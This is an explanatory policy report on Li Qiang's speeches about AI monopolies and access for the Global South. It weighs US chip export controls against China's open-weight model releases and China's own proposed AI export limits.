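# Li Qiang on technology monopolies, chip export controls and the Global South's access to AI

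## What Li Qiang has said about access to AI

Li Qiang, China's premier since March 2023, argues that monopolies and restrictions on technology will leave artificial intelligence in the hands of a few countries and companies. Most observers think he is referring to the United States, which limits the sale of advanced computer chips to China, although he does not name it. He has also promised that China will share its own AI with developing countries.

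As premier, Li heads the State Council, China's cabinet, and oversees the ministries and the day-to-day running of the economy. In the Communist Party he ranks second to Xi Jinping, who leads both the party and the state. At international meetings, a premier presents positions that the leadership has agreed on, so Li's speeches there are better evidence of Chinese policy than of his own views.

Several terms recur in the speeches and in reporting on them. An *export control* is a rule that forbids sending a technology abroad or requires a government licence to do so. *AI chips* are specialised processors for training and running large AI models, and *compute* is the processing power available for that work. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters other people can download, run and modify; Chinese officials usually say "open source". The *Global South* is a loose name for developing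 and lower-income countries, and China counts itself among them. *Capacity building* is a diplomatic term for helping a country gain the skills, equipment and institutions to use a technology itself.

### The speeches before July 2025

On 4 July 2024 Li opened the World AI Conference (WAIC), a government-backed event held every July in Shanghai. Much of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' official summary of his speech, *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024), concerns cooperation in general, but a few of the requests are specific. Li asked for "free trade in equipment", for data to flow across borders and for countries to keep industrial and supply chains stable. He also wanted an "open, fair and non-discriminatory environment for AI development", more help for developing countries with capacity building, and cheap AI services for small businesses and the public.

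The readout does not mention chips, though there was little need to name them. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China since October 2022, and a rule that lets a company sell a processor to buyers in one country but not another is discriminatory in the ordinary trade sense.

A year later Li raised the subject in Rio de Janeiro at the summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China, on 6 and 7 July 2025. According to the state news agency Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for commitment to building open world economy* (2025), he wanted AI to reach every industry and household, and he promised training programmes for the Global South. The host, Brazil's president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the summit that AI must not be "a privilege for the few", as D'Auria reported in *Artificial intelligence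 must not be a privilege for the few*. Li said something very similar in Shanghai three weeks later. He may not have taken the idea from Lula, but it was already circulating among the governments he wanted to reach.

### The monopoly passage

Li made his best-known remarks on access when he opened WAIC again on 26 July 2025. He said AI should become an international public good, criticized its governance as fragmented, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries agreed to found a year later. His warning about monopoly in the same speech made headlines abroad.

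English-language readers know that warning mainly through reports from three news agencies. Bloomberg's ran in The Star as *China warns of AI 'monopoly' as US effort quickens*, AFP's ran in Dawn as *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025), and Reuters' ran in the Cyprus Mail.

| Agency | What Li warned against | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, in The Star | "technological monopoly, controls and restrictions" | AI becomes "an exclusive game for a small number of countries and enterprises" |
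| AFP, in Dawn | "technological monopolies, controls and blockage" | AI becomes "the preserve of a few countries and a few enterprises" |
| Reuters, in the Cyprus Mail | (no quotation) | AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies |

The versions agree on the substance, though "exclusive game" sounds more hostile than "preserve" because it suggests players who keep others out. Both of the longer translations begin "If we engage in", which makes the sentence a warning to everyone, including Li's own government. The "we" may come from the translation, since Chinese conditionals often have no subject and an English translator has to supply one. Bloomberg also quoted the preceding sentence, in which Li described key resources and capabilities as "concentrated in a few countries and a few enterprises". On his account, this concentration already exists and controls would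 complete it.

Li mentioned monopoly and controls together, but they are different. A monopoly exists when one seller, or a handful, dominates a market. An export control is a government restriction on sales that the seller would often be glad to make. Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use, dominated its market in 2025, and US law also stopped it from selling its best chips to China. Li covered both situations by speaking of enterprises as well as countries, but he did not say how much of the blame fell on American firms and how much on the American government.

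Li made his remark about chips separately. AFP reported that he named "insufficient supply of computing power and chips" as a bottleneck, and Reuters reported that he also named limits on the exchange of talent. Sobhan (2025), in *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation* for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, combined Li's remarks on chips and access and presented the shortage as something that would happen if access stayed closed. In the agency reports, Li was describing a shortage that already existed.

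In the same speech, Li said that "China is willing to share its AI development experience and technological products," according to the state broadcaster's translation in CGTN's *Premier Li Qiang* (2025), and he mentioned the Global South in particular. He added that China would be more open with open-source technology and would take part in joint research. Reuters, as relayed in w.media's *China proposes global AI governance and open source sharing* (2025), reported that he wanted all countries and companies to have "equal rights to use" AI.

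The CGTN report includes the offer but doesn't mention monopoly or chips. The same is true of Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025) and of *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (Cao, 2025), written for the state-run China Daily. The evidence that officials cut the confrontational lines from the record is thin, because these are short English reports for foreign readers and cannot establish what the Chinese-language record contains. Official summaries also routinely leave out a good deal. The foreign ministry's readout of Xi's address to WAIC a year later, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), omits the line that foreign reporters quoted most, although the published full text includes it.

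### Why reporters took him to mean Washington

Part of the reason was that three days before the speech, the White House had published its AI Action Plan, a strategy of light regulation that aimed to secure American dominance in AI. President Donald Trump had also signed orders to loosen rules and expand energy supplies for data centres. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, attended the conference and told reporters that the speech "posed a clear contrast" to the Trump administration's "America First" view of AI. The Taipei Times carried his comment, along with a warning from Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese vice foreign minister, against "unilateralism and protectionism".

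The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because Li had invited other countries to the conference while still in Rio, more than two weeks before the Action Plan came out, and had objected to discrimination a year before that. The mention of chips is stronger evidence. If China was short of AI chips in 2025, the obvious political cause was the American controls, since no other government restricted sales of such chips to China on a comparable scale.

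In the reports, Li does not ask for the repeal of a particular rule or say whether China is one of the "few countries", though by most measures it ranks second among them. A year later, Poe Zhao, an analyst at the publication Hello China Tech, described the United States as clearly ahead in advanced chips and China as "its closest and most comprehensive competitor" in an interview for *China's Xi says AI should not be dominated by one country* (Ehret, 2026). The reports of the offer to the Global South give no amounts, dates or recipients.

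He also did not mention that China has the money for the best American chips but is not allowed to buy them, while a poor country with no large data centres could not afford them in any quantity, whatever the export rules. Li presented both as victims, and the case for that depends on whether controls aimed at China also reduce what other countries can get.

### At the United Nations and the G20

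At a UN meeting in New York on 23 September 2025, Li came closer to naming the act he objected to. The meeting was about the Global Development Initiative, a Chinese programme that Xi launched in 2021. In *Address by Chinese Premier Li Qiang at the high-level meeting* (Li, 2025), he opposed "putting up walls and barriers and blocking the flow of technology" and asked for faster technology transfer to remove what he called digital and AI divides. He criticised certain developed countries for withholding pledged development finance. He also promised a funding programme for digital capacity building and proposed an "AI+" initiative for international cooperation.

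The text of that initiative, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025), calls for governments to bring AI into public services, science, industry, culture and training. It is vague on access, proposing that countries share good practice and teaching resources and keep supply chains stable, but it has no clause on chips, computing power or open models. Three days later, in the General Assembly, Li again spoke of "walls and barriers". According to UN News' *China's Premier Li calls for solidarity, peace and shared economic prosperity* (2025), he was talking this time about tariffs and slow growth; on AI, he asked for quick progress on international rules and repeated the call for a cooperation organisation.

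At the G20 summit in Johannesburg that November, Li warned that new technology might create new inequalities, asked members to share the results of research, and invited more countries to join WAICO, according to the readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Li Qiang Attends the Second and Third Sessions* (2025). He also called for a fairer distribution of the benefits from critical minerals, the raw materials used in chips, batteries and weapons, many of which are refined in China. But he added that countries should take "a prudent approach to potential military and other applications".

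The readout does not mention export controls. But China had placed several rare earth metals under export licensing that April, and Washington also cites worries about military use as its reason for controlling chips. Li thus accepted the kind of argument about rare earths, where China is strong, that he resists about chips, where America is strong.

### Loss of control and the "digital iron curtain"

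By the summer of 2026 Li was talking more about the dangers of AI. On 24 June he spoke in Dalian at "Summer Davos", the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in China. He said the risks of losing control of AI and of ethical lapses were mounting, and that without matching governance "the fallout could be severe". Xinhua's short news item *China to continue to participate in global governance on AI* (2026) reported only this part of the speech.

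In *Address by H.E. Li Qiang*, Li (2026) complained that "technological walls, barriers and blockades" were spreading and said that some Chinese companies had faced "unfair external suppression". He also described the sharing he had offered in 2025 as already under way. He said that people around the world had downloaded China's large open-source models more than 10 billion times, and that open innovation was giving developing countries in particular affordable technology. He gave no breakdown by country, and the download count does not show how many of the people who downloaded a model used it.

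The Dalian speech is also better evidence than the 2025 one that official texts can differ from what Li says aloud. According to an Associated Press report, BNN Bloomberg's *Premier says China's tech advancements an 'opportunity' for the world* (2026), he praised two companies by name. They were Huawei, the telecoms and chip company that has long faced Western restrictions, and Unitree, a robot maker that the Pentagon had added to its list of Chinese military-linked companies earlier that month. Neither name appears in the foreign ministry's text. Either Li departed from a prepared script or someone edited the text afterwards.

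On 3 November 2026, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, a town in eastern China, Li said that China would respect other countries' legitimate cybersecurity concerns but oppose a "digital iron curtain", according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for people-centered internet development amid AI advances* (2026). The phrase alludes to the iron curtain that divided Europe into two blocs during the Cold War. He also promised technology transfer, knowledge sharing and support for digital infrastructure in the Global South, but the report again gives no figures.

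On the same day, a journalist asked the foreign ministry about the risks of the AI era, including the digital divide and an "overstretched concept of security". The ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, answered with Li's points in almost the same words, according to *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit*, an article in the state-run Global Times (Tao and Yin, 2026). The premier and the ministry were evidently using the same talking points.

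### Xi's speech of July 2026

Xi made the same case himself, which is the strongest sign that this is the leadership's position rather than Li's own. He took over the opening speech at WAIC on 17 July 2026. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, noted in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that it was his first in-person appearance there and a rare public speech by him on AI.

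Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, told the conference that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country". He called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others. He also wanted the Global South to get help with capacity building, to prevent a "new historical injustice in AI". Like Li, he accused nobody by name, and he mentioned the United States only once, as the site of the 1956 workshop where artificial intelligence got its name.

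News reports put Xi's point more bluntly. Ehret, for AFP, and Ng and Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, for the Associated Press, both reported him as saying that no single country should dominate AI. That is a fair paraphrase, but "dominate" is the reporters' word. Li had spoken of a few countries and a few enterprises, and had pointed to a shortage of chips. Xi spoke of one country and did not mention companies or chips, which makes it easier to guess which country he meant, though his complaint is less clear. It may extend beyond chips, since, as Ehret pointed out, the United States and the European Union had also restricted imports of Chinese technology on security grounds.

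Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks that policymakers in Washington will tend to dismiss such language, but that it is meant for the majority of countries, which have no leading AI laboratory of their own. She also thinks the pitch weakens as China becomes richer and more powerful, because it becomes harder for Beijing to present itself as part of the developing world.

Xi's complaint about "overstretching" and Li's promise at Wuzhen to respect "legitimate" security concerns nevertheless both imply that some security restrictions are justified. Neither man denies that a state may withhold technology to protect itself, but they object to how far the United States has taken that right. Whether it has gone too far on chips depends on how much advanced processors would add to China's military power and how much the controls harm everyone else.

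## The cases for and against restricting chip exports

### The controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They required a licence to send China advanced AI chips or the most advanced machines for making them. Nvidia began selling Chinese customers modified chips that fell just under the limits. A year later, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed the limits to cover those chips too. It also required licences for sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China, starting in November 2023 according to *Enforcement pause has limits*, a law-firm briefing. In December 2024 BIS added 140 organisations to its trade blacklist and tightened the rules again to hold back China's own production of advanced chips, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce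 Department strengthens export controls through new interim rules*.

The second Trump administration has both tightened and loosened the restrictions. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, and three months later it allowed them again, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. That December, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much stronger chip, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

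The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the H200 decision law in January 2026. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse a licence for such chips, but under the revision they judge each application on its merits, subject to several conditions. The exporter must show that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and its shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips first.

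But a Chinese company could also rent chips in Malaysia or Thailand and use them over the internet, which many American lawmakers regarded as a loophole. In November 2026 it became a scandal centred on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm that supplied computing power to Chinese customers. US and Singaporean authorities are investigating the firm over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China. On 16 November, the day Trump left for a trip that included a meeting with Xi, BIS issued new restrictions in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later.

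Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of compute to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That is roughly 760 H200s. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above this level have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products and posts on shopping sites and social media.

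| Buyer | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Company in China seeking H200-class chips | Licence, with case-by-case review and conditions |
| Company in China seeking stronger chips | Licence, with a presumption of refusal |
| Chinese-owned company in another country | Licence, with a presumption of refusal |
| Data centre anywhere that rents large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | Licence, with case-by-case review |
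| Buyer in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand | Licence, unless the buyer or its parent is American |
| Buyer in another country under a US arms embargo | Licence, with a presumption of refusal |
| Buyer in a country on other US security lists, which have long included Egypt and Pakistan | Licence |
| Buyer in most other countries | No licence, unless a Chinese owner or customer brings in one of the rules above |

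The presumptions of refusal and the terms for the H200 come from the January rule. Morrison Foerster does not list them among the provisions BIS changed in November.

### Li's argument in steps

Li has never set out his argument in order, but it is roughly as follows. Chips and AI capability are concentrated in a few countries and companies, and restrictions keep them there. Other countries can neither build their own AI nor negotiate the terms on which they get it. AI should therefore be openly shared.

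Hardly anyone disputes that AI computing power is concentrated in a few countries and companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset was in the United States and 15% in China. The dataset covers only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers, so the shares are rough, but a later count is unlikely to change their order. Spending is even more concentrated. ABC News cites an International Energy Agency figure of more than $400 billion in capital spending by five technology companies in 2025, which was expected to rise by another 75% in 2026.

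Li could quote the American government to support the claim that restrictions preserve this concentration. In the January rule, BIS cites "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority" and says the conditions should keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding America's. The cap on shipments serves the same purpose by tying China's permitted share to how many chips Americans have bought. This doesn't mean the controls caused the concentration. Nvidia's dominance, the small number of factories able to make such chips and the budgets of the largest American companies would all remain if BIS repealed every rule tomorrow.

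Very few countries have enough chips to train a model that can compete with the best American ones. Adapting an existing model to a local language, or running one for a health service, takes far fewer chips, so a country that cannot train a frontier model can still make good use of AI.

The evidence for the point about bargaining is stronger. BIS warned in the November rule that countries that "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. Malaysia, which has 117 data centres, complied within days. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that it told operators not to host or serve Megaspeed and six related companies after Washington blacklisted them on 24 November. A week later its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, complained to parliament that his officials could not enforce the American rules without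 knowing who was importing the chips, and asked Washington for the names (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026).

China's foreign ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry accused Washington of interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. It also threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

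Li's conclusion is the weakest part of his argument. A reader could accept the rest and still prefer a different remedy, such as subsidised cloud access or regional data centres. Open sharing of models also does not relieve the chip shortage he complains of, and China has few advanced chips to give away because it is short of them itself.

### The American case

The official case begins with military power. In the November rule, BIS says a rival with large amounts of compute could develop better weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, conduct cyber-espionage and sabotage, steal algorithms and spread disinformation. Civilian and military users need the same chips, and officials in Washington doubt that they could verify who is using them inside China, so they restrict the supply to both. BIS does not estimate how much the controls reduce any of these risks. The argument is most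 plausible for cyber-operations and intelligence, where the strongest models matter, and less plausible for many battlefield systems, which run on modest hardware.

American policy on the H200 fits this reasoning badly. If the chip is dangerous in Chinese hands, taking a quarter of the sale price does not make it safe. Defenders of the sales reply that the H200 is not Nvidia's best chip and that Chinese developers who rely on American hardware have less reason to build on Huawei's. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said roughly the same about the H20 in 2025. That is a respectable commercial strategy, but it is not the justification given in the rules. Trump made the purpose of the controls even less clear by suggesting that Lutnick may have held back restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect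 access to American AI* (2026). A control that officials delay for the sake of a summit looks more like a bargaining tool than a security measure, which lends some support to Xi's complaint about "overstretching".

Advocates of keeping a lead in AI treat it as a goal in its own right. They think AI will speed up research, including research on AI, so a lead of a few months could grow. Compute is the easiest ingredient to withhold because advanced chips come from a handful of factories, while skilled people can move abroad and researchers publish their ideas.

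Washington also says it wants to supply everyone else. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the federal government's new name for AI, commits the United States to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commercial purposes. Two programmes are meant to do this. An executive order of July 2025 set up the American AI Exports Program, under which companies, with government backing, assemble packages of chips, models and software for foreign buyers. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on the supply chain for chips, from minerals to data centres. Most of its first signatories were rich, though India joined in February 2026. Membership does not guarantee easy access. Singapore signed at the start, and eleven months later BIS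 named it as one of the five countries with a high risk of diversion.

Another argument for restricting exports is about safety and does not depend on rivalry with China. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that chips are practical to regulate because regulators can count them, large clusters are hard to hide, and few companies can make them. If a government had to stop a dangerous training run, it could trace the hardware and cut off supplies, which it cannot do with an algorithm. Spreading advanced chips widely would make this harder. Li has reason to take this argument seriously, since he warned in Dalian about the loss of control over AI.

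But the argument favours a chip supply that someone can control, which does not mean that the United States alone should control it. The argument also depends on the US government restraining its own companies, which have the most chips. And the controls may eventually defeat that purpose, because they give China a strong incentive to build a separate supply chain that American officials could not shut off.

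### Who else loses access

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, came closest to what Li describes. It required exporters to seek licences for advanced chips worldwide and added controls on the trained parameters of the most powerful closed models, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. Eighteen close allies and partners were largely exempt, while China and other arms-embargoed countries stayed shut out. Most countries fell in between, each with a cap equal to roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips up to 2027. The administration presented the rule as a bargain in which countries that accepted security conditions would get access to the best American models and chips, according to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*.

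It would have restricted countries such as India, Brazil and Malaysia that were planning large data centres. It would have mattered much less to poorer countries, because each buyer could import up to about 1,700 chips a year without counting toward the national cap. At $30,000 a chip, a commonly reported price for that generation, 1,700 chips would cost about $50 million, excluding buildings and electricity.

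After protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, just before most companies had to comply. The formal repeal came only with the November 2026 rule. In the meantime, BIS had also suspended controls that depended only on a chip's destination, provided no company from China or another embargoed country was involved, as explained in *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). Kenya and Ghana, for example, have not faced an enforced American chip cap at any point since 2022, so something other than export controls must explain why neither has become a major centre of AI computing.

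Price is one obstacle to the Global South's access to AI chips. ABC News reports that manufacturing capacity, advanced packaging and memory have all failed to keep up with demand, so small buyers compete with companies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year. Electricity is another obstacle. The International Energy Agency estimates that about 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have none, and a data centre needs an uninterrupted supply. Because chips are scarce, barring Chinese buyers may leave slightly more for others, though the American giants are better placed to buy them.

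The controls do hurt some developing countries directly, and Malaysia is the clearest case. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, worth RM123.5 billion. Banking executives said about half of all financing deals for new data centres had stalled even before BIS issued the November rule (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in South-East Asia "may not happen". Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has been calmer, calling the matter quite worrying but under control for now (Malaysiakini, 2026, *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions*).

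Malaysia stands to lose mainly the rent, construction work and tax revenue that Chinese tenants bring. That is a real cost, but it differs from Malaysians losing the use of AI. The licence requirement for the five countries is closer to the harm Li has in mind, because it applies even to a Malaysian university or a Brazilian start-up with no Chinese connection. American-owned companies in the same countries need no licence if their suppliers file reports. A Brazilian company may therefore find it easiest to rent advanced compute from an American cloud provider, which would leave a few enterprises with more of the market. BIS has not published refusal rates for the new licences, and the burden will be small if it approves nearly all of them quickly.

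US rules on exporting the H200 chip are stricter on paper for some of the poorest countries than for China. Sudan, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of Congo have long been on the list of countries under a US arms embargo. The January rule opened case-by-case review of the H200 only to buyers in China and Macau, and kept the presumption of refusal for the rest of the list. Few people in Khartoum are trying to buy an H200, but treating Sudan more strictly than China is hard to reconcile with a policy aimed at America's main rival.

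Access to models is a separate issue from access to chips. People usually reach the strongest closed models over the internet, on servers that the developer controls, so an order from the developer's own government can affect users everywhere. An order that took a model offline worldwide would not single out the Global South, since a bank in New York would lose the same service as a hospital in Nairobi. But the bank could lobby Congress or sue, while the hospital could do little but wait. Any government that plans to run public services on a foreign company's servers needs to account for that risk.

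### How far the controls have slowed Chinese AI

Chinese executives and officials have said that the controls hurt. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money, and Li called the chip shortage a bottleneck a year later. The amount of capacity Chinese companies have rented abroad also suggests that they lack enough good chips at home. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers delayed or cancelled after the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

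Export controls have affected Chinese models less than the gap in compute might suggest. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The controls probably account for some of that delay, but American companies also had more money and an earlier start, and nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed with free access to Nvidia's chips. A chip shortage may do more harm in ways that benchmarks don't measure, by limiting how many experiments a laboratory can run and how many customers it can serve.

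Leaks make the estimate harder still. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. At one to two kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, that is roughly 750,000 to 1.5 million chips. The record since 2022 therefore shows the effect of porous controls, which is little evidence of what strict ones would achieve. The November rule may offer a better test, but existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or cut off their Chinese customers, and models trained after that date will take months to appear.

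## China's open models and its own export limits

China has few advanced chips to spare, so software is easiest for it to share. Chinese companies have published the weights (the trained parameters) of many of their best models. These releases are the most concrete evidence behind Li's offer to the Global South, but in October 2026 the government proposed export controls on some of the same technology.

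### What an open-weight release gives its users

A model's weights are a large file of numbers. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model without paying the developer or sending it any data. Most well-known Chinese releases also carry licences that permit changes and commercial use, so a local team can fine-tune the model by continuing its training with the team's own examples. The developer cannot switch off a downloaded copy, whereas Anthropic switched off its strongest models for users everywhere after Washington's order of June 2026.

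Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit, used this freedom to adapt Alibaba's Qwen 3 to Ugandan languages, which most models handle badly because little text in them is online. In 2025 it further trained two versions of Qwen 3, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, on material in those languages. The resulting models, named Sunflower, can translate between the languages and give farmers advice in their own language. Sunbird then published the Sunflower weights too.

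Alibaba had already paid for the initial training, by far the most expensive step. Running the finished model is also cheap. At two bytes per parameter, the smaller Sunflower model needs about 28 gigabytes of memory. Compressing it to half a byte per parameter reduces that to about 7 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming laptop. If Alibaba stopped publishing models, Sunflower would keep working, but Sunbird would have to look elsewhere for a better model to build on.

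The largest open models are expensive to run. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and was then the world's largest open model, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Chinese open-source models reach a new height in parameter count* (2026). Even at half a byte each, its parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about ten Nvidia H200s. At $30,000 or more per chip, these would cost at least $300,000, not including servers or electricity. A university in a poor country would probably use Moonshot's online service instead. It would then depend on a foreign company, which open weights are supposed to make unnecessary.

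Users also rarely get the training data, so they cannot check what a model learned or rebuild it from scratch. Chinese models tend to follow Beijing's line on subjects such as Taiwan, and fine-tuning can reduce this only if the local team knows what to look for. Johanna Costigan noted in DigiChina's forum that Taiwan is building a model on its own government data and minority languages to depend less on Chinese models.

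### The use of Chinese models abroad

Microsoft provides better regional evidence than Li's download count. In January 2026, it estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. It put DeepSeek's market share at 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, and at more than a tenth in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek, and its estimates cover the second half of 2025, so they miss a year of rapid change. They also measure use of DeepSeek's own service rather than downloaded weights, and would not count a farmer who consults Sunflower.

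The highest shares are in countries where American AI services are restricted or unavailable. That supports part of Li's argument, since people who cannot get American AI turn to Chinese AI. In Africa, where most countries face no such barrier, price is a more likely explanation. Reuters attributed the spread of Chinese models since early 2025 to low prices and improving quality, in a report AsiaOne published as *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

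Downloads are more evenly split. Researchers from MIT and the model-sharing site Hugging Face found that models from Chinese developers made up 17.1% of the site's downloads in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8% for models from American developers. Many of those downloads came from automated systems or from developers in rich countries, so they are a poor guide to how many people in the Global South use the models.

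### Why Chinese companies publish their models

Chinese leaders describe open models as a public good. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, makes a safety argument for openness in *What is the "Chinese AI ban" about?* (2026). Training a leading model can take tens of thousands of chips, but testing one for dangerous behaviour takes far fewer, so once the weights are public, research institutes and governments elsewhere can run their own tests. This is true, and a reasonable answer to the American view that advanced AI is safest in a few hands. But if the testers find something dangerous, nobody can recall the copies.

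The history suggests more practical motives. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* traces the Chinese open models to late 2022, when Washington restricted chip exports and OpenAI launched ChatGPT within two months of each other. Chinese laboratories rushed to catch up, and many began by building on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, so American openness contributed to China's.

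The chip shortage also influenced what Chinese companies built. Kyle Chan said in written testimony to the US House of Representatives' committee on the Chinese Communist Party that these companies had turned to engineering solutions because they had less compute and money than their American rivals. They rely heavily on mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a model's parameters for each piece of text. Publishing the weights probably helps too, because customers then run the model on their own chips rather than the developer's.

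Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to release open models. A free model is good advertising for a company that few foreigners have heard of, and Alibaba can sell cloud computing to people who like Qwen. But Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, pointed out in the DigiChina forum that training costs are rising and companies will need more revenue, which makes closed models more tempting.

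Schaefer also thinks that Beijing sees a rare chance to "cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack", meaning the chips, models and software that work together, while cheap and open American alternatives are scarce. Dependence on open models comes from what surrounds them, such as cloud contracts, engineers who know one family of models, and the expectation of a better free version next year. Downloaded weights alone create little dependence, because a user can keep them indefinitely or replace them with a rival's.

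Commerce and the chip shortage best explain why Chinese companies began releasing model weights, since they started well before Li made openness part of China's diplomacy. Neither motive is permanent, because a company may close its models when it can earn more that way, and one with plenty of chips has less need for customers to run models on their own hardware. The government's wish for influence may keep models open for longer, but it also gives officials a reason to decide which ones leave the country.

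### The talks of mid-2026

By the summer of 2026, China's commerce ministry was leading meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, cites three people familiar with the talks. Two of them said the participants had discussed limits on both closed and more open models. One said officials had also discussed treating leaks of proprietary AI technology as national security offences and restricting who could fund AI start-ups.

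Two sources said the authorities feared, among other things, that Washington might use Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software flaws, to hack China. A Chinese model with similar abilities would be dangerous to China too, and publishing its weights would let anyone use it. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, compared the talks with the American restrictions on Anthropic a month earlier.

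Officials also wanted to keep companies from leaving. Manus, a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents, moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. In April 2026, China's state planning agency ordered the parties to undo the deal, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again.

The Straits Times also reported that China had expanded travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms. These curbs are at odds with Li's complaint about limits on the exchange of talent. They are also at odds with his offer to share China's experience, which is difficult if the people who have it need permission to travel.

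At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts had already proposed a system of controls, which a journal of the Supreme People's Court summarised. Basic open-source tools would require a simple filing, and more advanced ones would require security reviews. The state would bar the most sensitive frontier models from public release or keep them for domestic use. Industry participants reportedly warned regulators about tighter controls, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. The proposal that followed in October was milder than the experts' version, at least for open models.

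### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 are in AI and the rest are in medicine and solar power. *Announcement No. 48* (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026), which contains the proposal, also requires exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies, starting that day.

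The registration duty is already in force and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It applies when a company sells technology to a foreign buyer, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control in a way that also transfers the technology. Before the export, the company must report who will receive the technology, in which country and for what purpose, and estimate the deal's value. The announcement includes no approval step, so for now the ministry is only collecting information.

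The catalogue is still a draft. Public comments closed on 15 November, and no final version appears to have come out by early December. Once it takes effect, companies will need a licence to export restricted technologies and will not be able to export prohibited ones.

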